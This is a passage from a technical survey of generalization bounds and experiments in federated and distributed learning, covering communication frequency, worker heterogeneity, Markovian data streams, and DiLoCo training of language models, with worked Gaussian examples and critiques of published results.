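If we ignore the logarithms, the bound for ten rounds with $q = 1$ is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times the one-round bound, because the $L_r$ sum to 10. With $q = 0.5$, they sum to $1 + \frac14 + \frac1{16} + \dots \approx 1.33$, so the bound is only 1.15 times the one-round bound.

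If the total number of steps is fixed, adding rounds makes each one shorter, which leaves less time for the two models to move closer together. If each step multiplies their distance by $c < 1$, a round of $H$ steps has $q = c^H$, which approaches 1 as $H$ shrinks. Replacing ten rounds at $q = 0.5$ with a hundred rounds, each a tenth as long, gives $q = 0.93$. The bound is then 2.8 times the one-round value, and with still shorter rounds it grows roughly as $\sqrt R$.

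Sefidgaran and colleagues show that if each round instead adds a fixed number of new examples, so that the dataset grows with $R$, the bound goes to zero for any fixed $q$ below 1.

In the SVM runs with 50 workers, the estimated $q$ was below 1 for every $R$. The theorem, however, requires a single $q$ that works for every pair of starting models, and the kink in the SVM's hinge loss prevents this. In one dimension with $x = y = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, a model at 0.9999 moves to 1.0099 while one at 1.0001 does not move, so the distance between them grows 49-fold. The measured values describe typical pairs, so they make the theorem's conclusion plausible but do not meet its condition.

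The growth with $R$ also depends on how the proof counts information. For each round, it counts the information needed to describe the worker's weight vector in a small number of dimensions, however few examples the round uses. A round with one example per worker can therefore count as much as a round with a hundred, although the model could hardly learn as much from it.

Sefidgaran and colleagues also extend the advantage they claim over pooled training, a factor of order $\sqrt{\log K/K}$, to any number of rounds. But when each worker takes only one step per round, averaging is essentially the same as pooled training, so the advantage cannot come from splitting the data.

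### Measured gaps and test losses

Measured gaps also grow, which is the main reply to these doubts about the bounds. Sefidgaran and colleagues trained SVMs on the digits 1 and 6, as in their one-round experiment, with 100 examples per worker and 10, 20 or 50 workers. Each worker made 40 passes over its data, or 4,000 steps, whatever the value of $R$. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the gap grew with $R$ for every number of workers.

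The training risk kept falling as $R$ increased, but the test risk barely improved beyond five rounds. The pattern was similar for ten workers with 200 or 500 examples each. Communicating more than five times therefore helped little in this task, though it did no visible harm.

With a larger model, communicating too often increased the test loss. Sixteen workers trained ResNet-56, a deep image classifier, for 150 passes over CIFAR-10, with results averaged over five runs. The generalization gap again grew with $R$ while the training loss fell. The test loss was lowest at about $R = 100$ and rose at higher $R$. It was also lowest at an intermediate $R$ with two other step sizes.

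It is hard to say how many local steps that best value corresponds to. According to the description of the experiment, $R$ is the number of times the models are averaged in each pass over the data. But each worker has about 3,125 images, and a hundredth of that is about 31, which is less than the stated batch size of 128.

Sefidgaran and colleagues argue that ordinary overfitting cannot explain the wider gaps, because the amount of data and the number of steps do not change. This rules out longer training as the cause, but frequent averaging can still fit the combined data more closely in the same number of steps, and a closer fit often widens the gap however it is achieved. Separating any direct effect of frequent averaging from the effect of a closer fit would require comparing different values of $R$ at equal training loss.

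The rise in test loss for ResNet-56 is harder to dismiss. Sefidgaran and colleagues note that Gu and colleagues had observed a similar rise. It is consistent with both the flat-minima explanation and the one based on information, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

On medical records, test performance levelled off without getting worse. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), the workers were three institutions, each of which trained for one full pass over its data. Performance is the mean area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

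| Rounds | Mean area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.767 |
| 5 | 0.779 |
| 10 | 0.781 |
| 50 | 0.781 |

Most of the benefit came from the first five rounds, as with the SVMs. A second measure, which gives more weight to rare outcomes, rose from 0.291 to 0.308 after five rounds and was 0.307 after 50.

The number of rounds, $R$, can also distort comparisons between datasets. *Heterogeneity Matters even More in Distributed Learning* reports that the gap grows with $R$ when the differences between the workers' data stay fixed. Some experiments stop training when the training loss reaches a set value, which takes more rounds for some datasets than for others. The extra rounds can then widen the gap on their own, so a fair comparison needs the same $R$ for every dataset.

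### Streams of dependent data

The analyses so far treat examples as independent, but sensor readings and words in a text depend on what came before. Kavian, Sefidgaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap of Streaming Federated Learning with Markovian Data*, study workers that collect new sequences in each round and predict the next token, which can be a word fragment or a range of sensor values. Each worker collects $N$ independent sequences of $J$ tokens in total. Within a sequence, the next token depends only on the previous $c$ tokens. The bound is

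$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g] \le \frac{2B(1 + 2c) + \log v}{KR}\sum_{k,r}\sqrt{\frac{M_k\,R\,I_{k,r}}{2NJ}},$$

where $v$ is the number of different tokens, $B$ limits the size of the model's raw outputs, and $I_{k,r}$ is the information that a worker's model carries about the data of that round, given its starting model. The mixing parameter $M_k$ reflects how long worker $k$'s stream takes to forget its past. A stream that takes four times as long doubles the bound and needs four times as much data to make up for it. A worker with a slow stream affects only its own terms, so faster streams elsewhere partly compensate.

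Kavian and colleagues summarize the effect of communication as a factor of order $\sqrt{R/N}$ when all other quantities stay fixed. One of those quantities is the information per round, $I_{k,r}$, which should shrink as rounds get shorter. If a fixed amount of information is spread evenly over the $R$ rounds, $R\,I_{k,r}$ is constant and the bound no longer depends on $R$.

The paper also derives explicit bounds for two simple predictors, a linear one and one with a single attention layer. These bounds again contain the contraction factor $q$, but the average over rounds is now outside the square root. Ignoring logarithms, going from one round to ten still multiplies the bound by 3.2 if $q = 1$, but reduces it to 0.63 of its one-round value if $q = 0.5$. The paper's plot of the bound uses $q = 1$.

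One experiment used small GPT-style language models with about 25 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories. The stories were divided among two, four or eight workers, each of which took 10,000 steps in total, and the number of rounds, $R$, ranged from 1 to 40. Across three runs per setting, the gap widened as $R$ grew, for every number of workers, because the training loss fell faster than the test loss. Since the test loss still fell, more frequent averaging gave better language models despite the wider gap.

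A smaller network that predicts electricity transformer data behaved the same way. More rounds also lowered the training loss and widened the gap on a second electricity series and on air-quality measurements from Beijing.

Kavian and colleagues suggest that frequent communication can lead to overfitting, but they caution that a smaller gap does not necessarily mean a lower test error. In the language-model runs, a single round ($R = 1$) gave the smallest gap but the highest test loss.

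### When workers reuse their data

Most of this theory assumes that a worker uses each example in only one round. In ordinary FedAvg, workers reuse their whole shards, so the model at the start of a later round already depends on the examples the worker is about to use.

Sefidgaran and colleagues extend one of their bounds to the case where rounds reuse data. The extended bound has extra terms for the information a round's starting model already contains about that round's data, and for the information later models gain when the same data are used again. They expect these terms to be small if there are many workers and the data of different rounds overlap little, but they leave a rigorous analysis to future work. This argument does not cover ordinary FedAvg, where every round uses the same data.

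They also consider workers that keep the division into $R$ parts but go through all the parts several times. The bound then adds up the information from every pass. They expect most of it to come from the first few passes, which is plausible for a model that soon stops changing, but they do not prove this.

The neural network experiments provide some evidence that the gap also grows with $R$ when workers reuse data, although the theory for that case is incomplete. The ResNet-56 workers went through the same parts of the data 150 times, and the gap still grew. In the TinyStories runs, each worker processed about 164 million tokens, but the experiment used only 8% of the corpus, so the workers must have read their shards many times.

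When workers reuse data, it also matters what the experimenter holds fixed. If each round has a fixed number of local steps, more rounds mean more training as well as more frequent averaging. The stability bound for convex losses then allows a wider gap even if communication has no separate effect.

### Choosing how often to average

Sefidgaran and colleagues agree that the aim is a low test loss. They point out that a single round may give the smallest gap, but it leaves the training risk too high to minimize the population risk. They propose choosing $R$ to minimize a weighted sum of the estimated training risk, the estimated gap and the amount of communication. This would be most useful before training, when there are no trained models to test, but it would require much tighter bounds than the present ones. Once models have been trained with several values of $R$, we can compare them on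 held-out data without any bound.

Gholami and Seferoglu (2024), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Communication Efficient Federated Learning*, propose averaging the early layers of a network less often than the last ones. Early layers detect general features such as edges and shapes, which are useful for every worker's images. When five workers trained ResNet-20 on different classes of CIFAR-10, their early layers stayed more similar across workers between averagings than their final layers did.

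Gholami and Seferoglu's theoretical argument uses a bound that falls as the number of local steps and examples per round grows. The bound applies to strongly convex losses and to a per-round substitute for the gap, like the one Barnes and colleagues used. It also contains a term that neither more data nor more steps can reduce. Gholami and Seferoglu reason that the early layers account for most of the model's complexity and so have the most to gain from longer rounds.

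In the main experiments, the workers averaged the final layer every 5 steps and the convolutional layers every 50. When all five workers had similar data, accuracy rose from 87.6% to 88.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 94.8% to 95.4% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Gholami and Seferoglu call these gains negligible, but the method also cut communication by about 90%. For OPT-125M, a small language model, the test loss after fine-tuning fell only from 1.250 to 1.248.

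The effect was much larger when they sorted the images by label before dividing them among the workers:

| Steps between averagings of the early layers | Accuracy, SVHN | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Parameters communicated per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (ordinary FedAvg) | 70.1% | 46.5% | 2.34 billion |
| 25 | 81.1% | 52.0% | 0.47 billion |
| 50 | 81.2% | 52.2% | 0.24 billion |
| 125 | 72.0% | 38.1% | 0.10 billion |
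| 250 | 63.8% | 28.5% | 0.05 billion |
| 500 | 58.4% | 28.2% | 0.03 billion |

Accuracy peaks at an intermediate communication frequency and then drops sharply. Gholami and Seferoglu attribute the peak to better generalization and the drop to poor optimization. The comparison reports only test accuracy, so it does not show whether the generalization gap narrowed or the training loss fell.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. A separate test varied which layers counted as early, again averaging every 5 and 50 steps. The best of the six divisions tested reached 71.1% on SVHN and 46.9% on CIFAR-10, hardly more than ordinary FedAvg. The 81.2% in the main experiment comes from a division not among those six.

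## When the workers' data differ

Real workers rarely draw their data from one distribution, because people type different words and hospitals treat different patients. Some researchers have proved bounds on the generalization gap that grow with these differences, and others bounds that shrink with them. Their experiments disagree in the same way. A version of the Gaussian example that can be solved exactly helps show what each side is measuring.

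### A two-level Gaussian example

Let worker $k$'s examples have mean $m_k$ and variance $v$. The means vary across workers with variance $s^2$, which measures the heterogeneity. Each worker's model is the mean of its shard, and the loss is the squared distance in one dimension.

The averaged model is the mean of all $nK$ examples. Its expected losses are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{on the training examples:}\quad & v\Big(1 - \frac{1}{nK}\Big) + s^2\Big(1 - \frac1K\Big),\\
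\text{on new examples from the same workers:}\quad & v\Big(1 + \frac{1}{nK}\Big) + s^2\Big(1 - \frac1K\Big),\\
\text{on examples from workers never seen:}\quad & v\Big(1 + \frac{1}{nK}\Big) + s^2\Big(1 + \frac1K\Big).
\end{aligned}$$

As before, the first term changes sign because each training example pulls on the average. The second term changes sign for the same reason at the level of workers, since each participating worker's mean makes up $1/K$ of the average.

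On the participating workers' distributions, the gap is $2v/(nK)$, whatever $s^2$ is. On workers never seen, it is

$$2\left(\frac{s^2}{K} + \frac{v}{nK}\right).$$

For ten workers with 20 examples each and $v = 1$:

| $s^2$ | Training risk | Test loss, participating workers | Test loss, absent workers | Worker's own model on its own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 1.005 | 1.005 | 1.05 |
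| 0.05 | 1.040 | 1.050 | 1.060 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.445 | 1.455 | 1.555 | 1.05 |

The gap on participating workers is 0.01 in every row, while the test loss rises from 1.005 to 1.455. The loss rises because one model cannot be close to ten different means, and the gap stays small because the model fits those workers' old and new examples almost equally badly. Pooled training gives the same model here, so neither the gap nor the higher loss comes from splitting the data.

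### Workers that took part and workers that did not

Yuan and colleagues separate the two sources of error. The out-of-sample gap is the averaged model's loss on new data from the participating workers minus its training risk. The participation gap is its loss on workers that did not take part minus its loss on those that did. In the Gaussian example, the two gaps are $2v/(nK)$ and $2s^2/K$, respectively.

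Collecting more data from the same workers reduces only the out-of-sample gap. With $s^2 = 0.5$ and ten workers holding 20 examples each, the total gap for absent workers is 0.11. Increasing the total to 2,000 examples by giving each worker 200 lowers the gap to 0.101, but using 100 workers with 20 examples each lowers it to 0.011.

Pollsters who interview whole households or villages face the same problem. Filatrella and colleagues trace the idea of an "effective sample size" to Kish, who introduced it in 1965. In the last row of the table, 200 examples from ten workers estimate the overall mean only as precisely as 27 examples from 27 different workers would.

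Yuan and colleagues measured both gaps on natural federated datasets, whose examples already belong to particular people or devices, and on synthetic ones, which experimenters make by dividing an ordinary dataset. The results differed, so the way a dataset is divided can affect a simulation's estimate of generalization. The difference probably arises because many synthetic splits assign examples by label. A classifier that has learned all ten digits should do about as well on a new worker holding any two of them as on the workers it was trained on, but a new person may write digits in a way that no participant did. Yuan and colleagues propose a "semantic" split, meant to imitate natural groups, for experimenters without natural data.

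### Guessing who took part

In their work on conditional mutual information, Wang and colleagues bound the two gaps separately. The method uses an imaginary experiment:

1. For each of the $K$ places, draw two candidate workers and flip a coin to decide which one takes part.
2. For each training example of a worker, draw two candidates and flip a coin to decide which one the worker trains on.
3. Train the model, then measure how much it reveals about the coin flips to someone who knows all the candidates.

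Write $V$ for the coins that choose workers, $U$ for the coins that choose examples and $\tilde Z$ for all the candidate examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap on absent workers is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(\bar w; V \mid \tilde Z, U)}{K}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,I(\bar w; U \mid \tilde Z, V)}{nK}}.$$

The first term bounds the participation gap, and the second term bounds the out-of-sample gap. If all workers' data come from the same distribution, the first term is zero, because the model then contains no additional information about which workers took part.

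A coin flip contains at most $\log 2$ nats of information, so each term is at most 1.18, whereas ordinary mutual information can be infinite. If the loss never exceeds 1, however, a bound above 1 is useless.

If the information stays constant as workers join, the bound on the participation gap falls as $1/\sqrt K$. Wang and colleagues improve this to $1/K$ when the training risk is close to zero. For Bregman losses and one round of averaging, they get a factor of $1/K$ in both terms of the bound without that condition. This agrees with the Gaussian example, where averaging divides a single worker's participation gap, $2s^2$, by exactly $K$.

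Their rate for private training is too good, however. If each worker's method is $\varepsilon$-differentially private, they state a bound of order

$$\frac1K\left(\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{K}} + \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{n}}\right).$$

Multiplied by $K$, this goes to zero as $n$ and $K$ grow. In the two-level example with data confined to a fixed range, each worker can make its mean private by adding enough noise. The noise needed shrinks as the shard grows, so $K$ times the participation gap approaches $2s^2$, not zero, because this kind of privacy hides a single example but not what all $n$ of a worker's examples have in common.

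Wang and colleagues tested their bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10, running FedAvg for 300 rounds with five local passes per round. They sorted the images by label, cut them into 200 blocks and gave each worker two blocks, so most workers saw only about two classes. The bounds stayed below 1 and came close to the measured gap in classification error on both datasets. The version for low training risk was much tighter on MNIST, where the network made few training errors, while the square-root version was usually tighter on CIFAR-10.

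### More than two levels

Workers may belong to groups, as hospitals belong to countries. Filatrella and colleagues describe such data as a tree, in which each group is a random draw from the level above. Their bound for Lipschitz losses has one term per level for how much the final model's distribution shifts when one learns which of two candidates at that level was used. They measure this shift by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

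For Gaussian data with absolute error as the loss, both the gap and the bound have simple formulas. With two levels they are

$$\text{gap} \approx \sqrt{\frac2\pi}\;\frac{\dfrac{s^2}{K} + \dfrac{v}{nK}}{\sqrt{s^2 + v}}, \qquad \text{bound} = \frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\left(\frac{s}{K} + \frac{\sqrt v}{nK}\right).$$

With ten workers, 20 examples per worker, $s^2 = 0.5$ and $v = 1$, the gap is 0.036 and the bound is 0.085. More than nine tenths of each comes from the differences between workers, because there are only ten workers to average over, compared with 200 examples.

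The bound falls at the same rate as the gap as workers and examples are added, but it gets looser with each additional level. When $J$ levels have equal variance, the bound is about $\sqrt{2J}$ times the gap, which is a factor of 2 for two levels and 4 for eight.

For losses between 0 and 1, Filatrella and colleagues prove that their bound implies both the main bound of Wang and colleagues and a bound for workers whose distributions are fixed in advance, in which the term for choosing workers disappears. Their bound for private training is much weaker because it does not fall as the number of workers grows. With two levels and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ at each, it is 0.41 for both ten workers and a thousand.

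### When a worker should keep its own model

A worker that cares only about its own data can ignore the average and use the model it trained alone. In the Gaussian example, that model has an expected test loss of $v + v/n$ on the worker's own distribution. The averaged model does better if

$$s^2\Big(1 - \frac1K\Big) + \frac{v}{nK} < \frac vn, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad s^2 < \frac vn .$$

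Whether averaging helps a worker does not depend on the number of workers, $K$. Averaging removes a fraction $1 - 1/K$ of the worker's sampling error but adds the same fraction of the variance between workers, so it helps only when the sampling error is larger than that variance. With $v = 1$ and $s^2 = 0.05$, workers with fewer than 20 examples gain from averaging and workers with more than 20 lose, whether ten or a million take part.

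*Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (2021) extends this choice to smooth, strongly convex losses. Its measure of heterogeneity, which corresponds to $s$, is based on how far the workers' best parameters are from a common model. For the excess risk averaged over the workers, either FedAvg or purely local training achieves the best possible worst-case rate. The better choice between them changes when the squared heterogeneity is around the number of workers divided by the total number of examples, or $1/n$, which matches the Gaussian condition. A worker can choose between the two without knowing the heterogeneity.

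The theorem ignores constant factors, and these matter most near the switch. With $s^2 = v/n = 0.05$ and ten workers, both the averaged model and a worker's own model have an excess risk of 0.05 on that worker's data. The midpoint between the two models lowers this to 0.0275. The paper therefore recommends the two simple methods as a starting point for finding better ones.

New workers without data do not have this choice. For them, the averaged model always beats another worker's model, by $(s^2 + v/n)(1 - 1/K)$ in the Gaussian example. Heterogeneity therefore makes averaging more valuable to new workers, while making it less valuable to workers with large shards.

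### Bounds that grow with heterogeneity

Sun, Niu and Wei (2024), in *Understanding Generalization of Federated Learning via Stability*, study three algorithms. When workers' data differ, each worker's local steps pull its model towards its own optimum, an effect known as client drift. FedAvg does nothing to prevent it. The other two do:

- FedProx has each worker minimize its training risk plus a penalty, $\|w - \bar w\|^2/(2\eta)$, on moving away from the model $\bar w$ that it received.
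- SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each local step. A worker subtracts its own gradient at $\bar w$ and adds the average gradient of all the workers there, so at the start of a round every worker heads the same way.

Sun and colleagues measure heterogeneity by the total variation distance $D_k$, the largest difference between the probabilities that worker $k$'s distribution and the average distribution give to any event. For convex losses and equal shards, their FedAvg bound is

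$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g] \le \frac{2G}{nK}\sum_{r=0}^{R-1} \eta H(1 + \alpha\eta H)\Big(2G D_{\max} + \mathbb{E}\|\nabla L(\bar w^{(r)})\| + \sigma\Big),$$

where $D_{\max}$ is the largest $D_k$, $\bar w^{(r)}$ is the averaged model after $r$ rounds, and $\sigma$ limits the gradient noise within a worker.

In the stability proof, how far replacing an example can move the model depends on the length of the gradient at that example. Sun and colleagues split this length into the gradient of the overall risk, the noise, and the difference between the worker's average gradient and the overall one. That difference is at most $2GD_k$, so the bound depends on heterogeneity.

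But the loss is Lipschitz, so no gradient is longer than $G$, and the earlier convex bound, $2G^2\eta T/(nK)$, holds for any mixture of distributions. The bound that includes heterogeneity is useful when its bracketed term is smaller than $G$, which can happen once training has nearly converged, but it does not show that heterogeneity widens the gap.

An earlier example shows that the gap can even move the other way. Let the loss be $zw$, with $z$ equal to $G$ or $-G$, and suppose half the workers see mostly $G$ and the other half mostly $-G$, in mirror-image proportions. The gap depends only on the variance within each worker:

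| Share of each worker's more common value | Exact gap | Bound of Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 2.73 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 |

The values are in units of $G^2\eta T/(nK)$. In the last row, each worker holds $n$ copies of one number, so new data from the same workers are identical to the old. The expected test loss is the same in all three rows, and only the training loss changes.

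The bounds also cannot be used to rank the algorithms. For convex losses, the heterogeneity term grows as $R$ for FedAvg and as $R^{1/12}$ for SCAFFOLD, but the FedAvg result uses constant step sizes, while the SCAFFOLD result uses shrinking ones. For nonconvex losses, both results use shrinking step sizes, and the term grows more slowly for FedAvg ($R^{1/24}$) than for SCAFFOLD ($R^{1/8}$). Sun and colleagues caution against comparing algorithms by their bounds.

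Sun and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with ten workers. They assigned a fraction $\rho$ of the data by label, two digits per worker, and mixed the rest evenly across the workers. They compared five values of $\rho$ from 0 to 1, stopping each run when the training loss reached a chosen level or after 1,000 steps. For all three algorithms, the difference between test and training loss increased with $\rho$. A second way of dividing the digits gave the same pattern.

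### Bounds that shrink with heterogeneity

Kavian, Chor, Sefidgaran and Zaidi reach the opposite conclusion in *Heterogeneity Matters even More in Distributed Learning* (2025). They compare different ways of distributing $M$ groups of data among the workers, with each group confined to a ball of the same radius. In the most heterogeneous arrangement, each worker draws from one group. In the next, each worker draws from two neighbouring groups, and so on until every worker draws from all $M$. The test data always come from an equal mixture of all the groups.

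For one round of averaging with support vector machines (SVMs), their bound on the expected margin gap is, up to a constant factor,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\Big(\frac{\rho_k}{K\theta}\Big)^2\log(nK)\,\log\max\Big\{3, \frac{K\theta}{\rho_k}\Big\} + \log\max\Big\{1, \frac{4n\|b_k\|}{K\theta}\Big\}\right]}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the margin, $b_k$ is the centre of worker $k$'s data, and $\rho_k$ is the radius of one ball plus the largest distance between the centres of the worker's groups. A worker with one group has a small $\rho_k$, even if its data lie far from the other workers' data. Its model has to tell apart only inputs that are close together, so a coarser description of the model is enough.

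Suppose two workers each draw data from their own ball of radius 2, one centred at $-2$ and the other at $2$. Then $\rho_k = 2$. If both workers draw from both balls, $\rho_k$ rises to 6. With 1,000 examples per worker, $\theta = 1$ and all constants set to 1, the bound for the heterogeneous case is about half the bound for the case where both workers draw from both balls.

With many workers, the second term matters more, and it depends on where the data lie relative to the origin. One example has six balls of radius 1 in a row, with centres one unit apart, and 48 workers with 1,000 examples each. If the first ball is centred at the origin, the most heterogeneous arrangement has a bound 11% lower than the homogeneous one. If the origin is in the middle of the row, the heterogeneous bound is 3.6 times higher than the homogeneous one, because the homogeneous workers' data are then centred at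 zero and their second term vanishes. So the theorem gives a lower bound for heterogeneous data only when the radius term dominates.

The Gaussian example supports the general idea more directly. Fix the $K$ worker means, with variance $s^2$ among them, and let every worker draw either from its own distribution or from the mixture of all of them. The gap is $2v/(nK)$ in the first case and $2(v + s^2)/(nK)$ in the second. With ten workers, 20 examples each, $v = 1$ and $s^2 = 0.5$:

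| Each worker draws from | Training risk | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own distribution | 1.4950 | 1.5050 | 0.010 |
| The mixture | 1.4925 | 1.5075 | 0.015 |

Here heterogeneity reduces the test loss as well as the gap. When workers draw from the mixture, the number of examples from each group varies by chance, but when each worker has its own group, the numbers are equal. Stratified sampling makes survey estimates more precise in the same way. A pooled model trained on the same examples would benefit just as much, so the advantage comes from collecting equal numbers from each group rather than from dividing the groups among workers.

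### What the experiments held fixed

Kavian, Chor and colleagues also measured the gap, first by training SVMs on two workers with synthetic 100-dimensional data drawn from two balls as described above. Over 300 runs, the gap was smaller with heterogeneous data at every radius. But they note that in this experiment the training risk can rise by more than the gap falls, which raises the test loss. They do not claim that heterogeneity improves the test loss in general.

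Two other experiments varied how a fixed set of images was divided between two workers, which rules out the effect of stratified sampling. In one, networks learned to tell even digits from odd ones. At one extreme, one worker had the digits 0 to 3 and the other had 4 to 7, so both had equal shares of even and odd digits, but the shapes of their digits differed. The workers trained for 200 passes and averaged once. In the other experiment, the workers had different proportions of two CIFAR-10 classes and trained for 150 rounds. In both experiments, the generalization gap shrank as the workers' data became more different.

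They report only the generalization gap for these two experiments. A network that performs badly can also have a small gap, so these results don't show whether the averaged networks performed well.

To explain the clash with Sun and colleagues, they point to the extra rounds that more heterogeneous data need to reach a given training loss. They repeated their own two-class experiment with a stopping rule like that of Sun and colleagues, at training losses of 0.05 and 0.10. The gap then grew with heterogeneity. (The main text gives the dataset as MNIST and the appendix as CIFAR-10.)

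Sun and colleagues report that they stopped their runs at a set training loss, so the number of rounds did vary. This makes the explanation plausible but does not confirm it, because the repeated experiment had two workers and two classes, not ten workers and ten digits. The explanation also applies only to the experiments, since Sun and colleagues' bound grows with heterogeneity even when the number of rounds is fixed.

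Nor is a fixed number of rounds clearly the fairer comparison. It keeps the amount of training equal but lets the training loss differ, which also affects the gap. Stopping at a fixed training loss does the reverse. Invented losses show how both findings can be true of the same system:

| Workers' data | Rounds | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
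| Different | 100 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Different | 300 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Heterogeneity narrows the generalization gap when runs are compared after 100 rounds, but widens it when they are compared at a training loss of 0.05. The test loss is higher with heterogeneous data in both comparisons.

Kavian, Chor and colleagues note that comparing generalization gaps at equal training loss amounts to comparing test losses. The MNIST experiments of Sun and colleagues are therefore evidence that heterogeneity raises the test loss, even after extra rounds bring the training loss down to the same level. The effect can be large when the number of steps is limited. In Gholami and Seferoglu's experiments, sorting the images by label roughly halved FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

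## Language-model training with many replicas

The largest models now trained by averaging are language models. Each worker, called a replica in the papers, is a group of processors. Replicas may sit in different data centres, and they average rarely because the links between sites are slow. Privacy is not a factor, and the replicas usually draw their text from one large collection, so heterogeneity is small. The generalization gap is probably small too, which affects what can be learned by comparing different numbers of workers.

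### DiLoCo

The standard method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which a group at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It follows the same pattern as FedAvg but uses two optimizers:

```
choose a starting model w, and set m = 0
repeat for R rounds:
    each worker k, in parallel:
        w_k ← w
        take H AdamW steps on batches from shard k
    Δ ← w − (w_1 + ... + w_K) / K
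    m ← μ·m + Δ
    w ← w − ν·(Δ + μ·m)
```

The inner optimizer, AdamW, keeps running means of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Each worker keeps its own running means from round to round and never shares them. The outer optimizer treats the average change $\Delta$ as a gradient and applies it with Nesterov momentum.

With $\nu = 1$ and $\mu = 0$, the new model is the plain average. With momentum, if $\Delta$ stays the same from round to round, the model eventually moves by $\nu\Delta/(1-\mu)$ per round, which is $6\Delta$ for $\nu = 0.6$ and $\mu = 0.9$.

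The usual alternative, data-parallel training, averages the machines' gradients at every step before the optimizer uses them, and so amounts to pooled training.

### Why one pass leaves almost no gap

Language models have usually trained on most of their text only once. The loss on a batch of fresh text is computed before the model trains on it, so the loss logged at each step is an unbiased estimate of the population risk at that step. A generalization gap can arise only because the final model does slightly better on text it has trained on once than on new text.

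The earlier stability bound for SGD on convex losses, $2G^2\eta T/(nK)$, shows how this depends on the number of workers. If the batches of all $K$ workers add up to $B$ examples, a single pass takes $T = nK/B$ steps, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g] \le \frac{2G^2\eta}{B}.$$

The number of workers and the length of training both cancel out of the formula. The formula is only a guide here, because language-model losses are not convex and the training uses AdamW rather than SGD. But if the generalization gap is close to zero for every $K$, a difference in test loss must be mostly a difference in training loss, so it measures how well the workers optimized rather than how well the result generalizes.

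The studies that vary the number of replicas report held-out loss and benchmark scores but not the generalization gap, so this conclusion is inferred from how they used the text. The loss is the average of $-\log p$ over tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A difference of 0.01 in loss corresponds to a change of about 1% in the geometric mean of that probability.

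### What adding workers costs

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, compared DiLoCo with data-parallel training on C4, a collection of web text. They used about 20 tokens per parameter and averaged every 30 steps. For models up to 2.4 billion parameters, they searched for the best batch size and learning rates separately for each number of workers. For the two largest models they used settings predicted from the smaller ones. The evaluation losses include:

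| Parameters | Tokens | Data-parallel | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 1.8 billion | 3.167 | 3.162 | 3.182 | 3.213 | 3.265 |
| 550 million | 11 billion | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 48 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | – |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | – |

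In models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, every doubling of the number of workers raised the loss. The increase was smaller in larger models. Going from one worker to eight raised the loss by 0.103 at 90 million parameters and by 0.034 at 2.4 billion.

DiLoCo with a single worker beat data-parallel training at every model size. A single worker has nothing to average, so this advantage comes from the outer optimizer. DiLoCo with two workers beat data-parallel training from 2.4 billion parameters upwards, but it was slightly worse than or equal to DiLoCo with one worker, so this result doesn't show a benefit of averaging.

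These small differences also depend on the settings. Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for the large models both by fitting each number of workers separately and by fitting all of them together. At 10 billion parameters, the single-worker loss was 2.103 with the separate fit and 2.086 with the joint fit. The 0.017 difference is about four times DiLoCo's reported advantage over data-parallel training.

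Charles and colleagues fitted the loss as proportional to $N^{-0.0985}K^{0.0116}$ for $N$ parameters and $K$ workers. By this formula, doubling the number of workers raises the loss by 0.8%, which a model 8.5% larger, trained on 8.5% more text, would offset. With eight workers instead of one, the model has to be 28% larger to reach the same loss. The formula gives the same percentage increase in loss at every model size, but the measured increase shrinks as models grow. A formula in which the effect of $K$ depends on $N$ better predicted the held-out losses at 2.4 billion parameters.

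Extrapolation is risky here. The separate fits for data-parallel training and for four workers cross at roughly 4 billion parameters, so four workers should do better above that size. In the actual runs, four workers were still 0.006 worse at both 4 billion and 10 billion parameters.

### Fixed global or fixed local batches

With a fixed token budget, adding workers means either keeping the global batch the same, which gives each worker a smaller batch and noisier gradients, or keeping each worker's batch the same, which enlarges the global batch and reduces the number of training steps. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) tests both options. Its version of DiLoCo sends the model in pieces, continues training while a piece is in transit, and compresses each number to four bits.

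Their longest runs kept each worker's batch fixed, so four workers took half as many steps as two. These are the evaluation losses for a model with a billion parameters, trained on the Dolma text collection with 100 steps between averagings:

| Tokens | Data-parallel | 2 workers | 4 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.73 |
| 100 billion | 2.52 | 2.51 | 2.54 |
| 250 billion | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.47 |

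The penalty for going from two workers to four fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as training got longer. Some of this penalty probably comes from halving the number of steps, which matters most in short runs. A data-parallel run with the doubled batch would isolate this effect, but the table doesn't include one. Where the penalty was 0.02, four workers sent about 800 times less data than data-parallel training.

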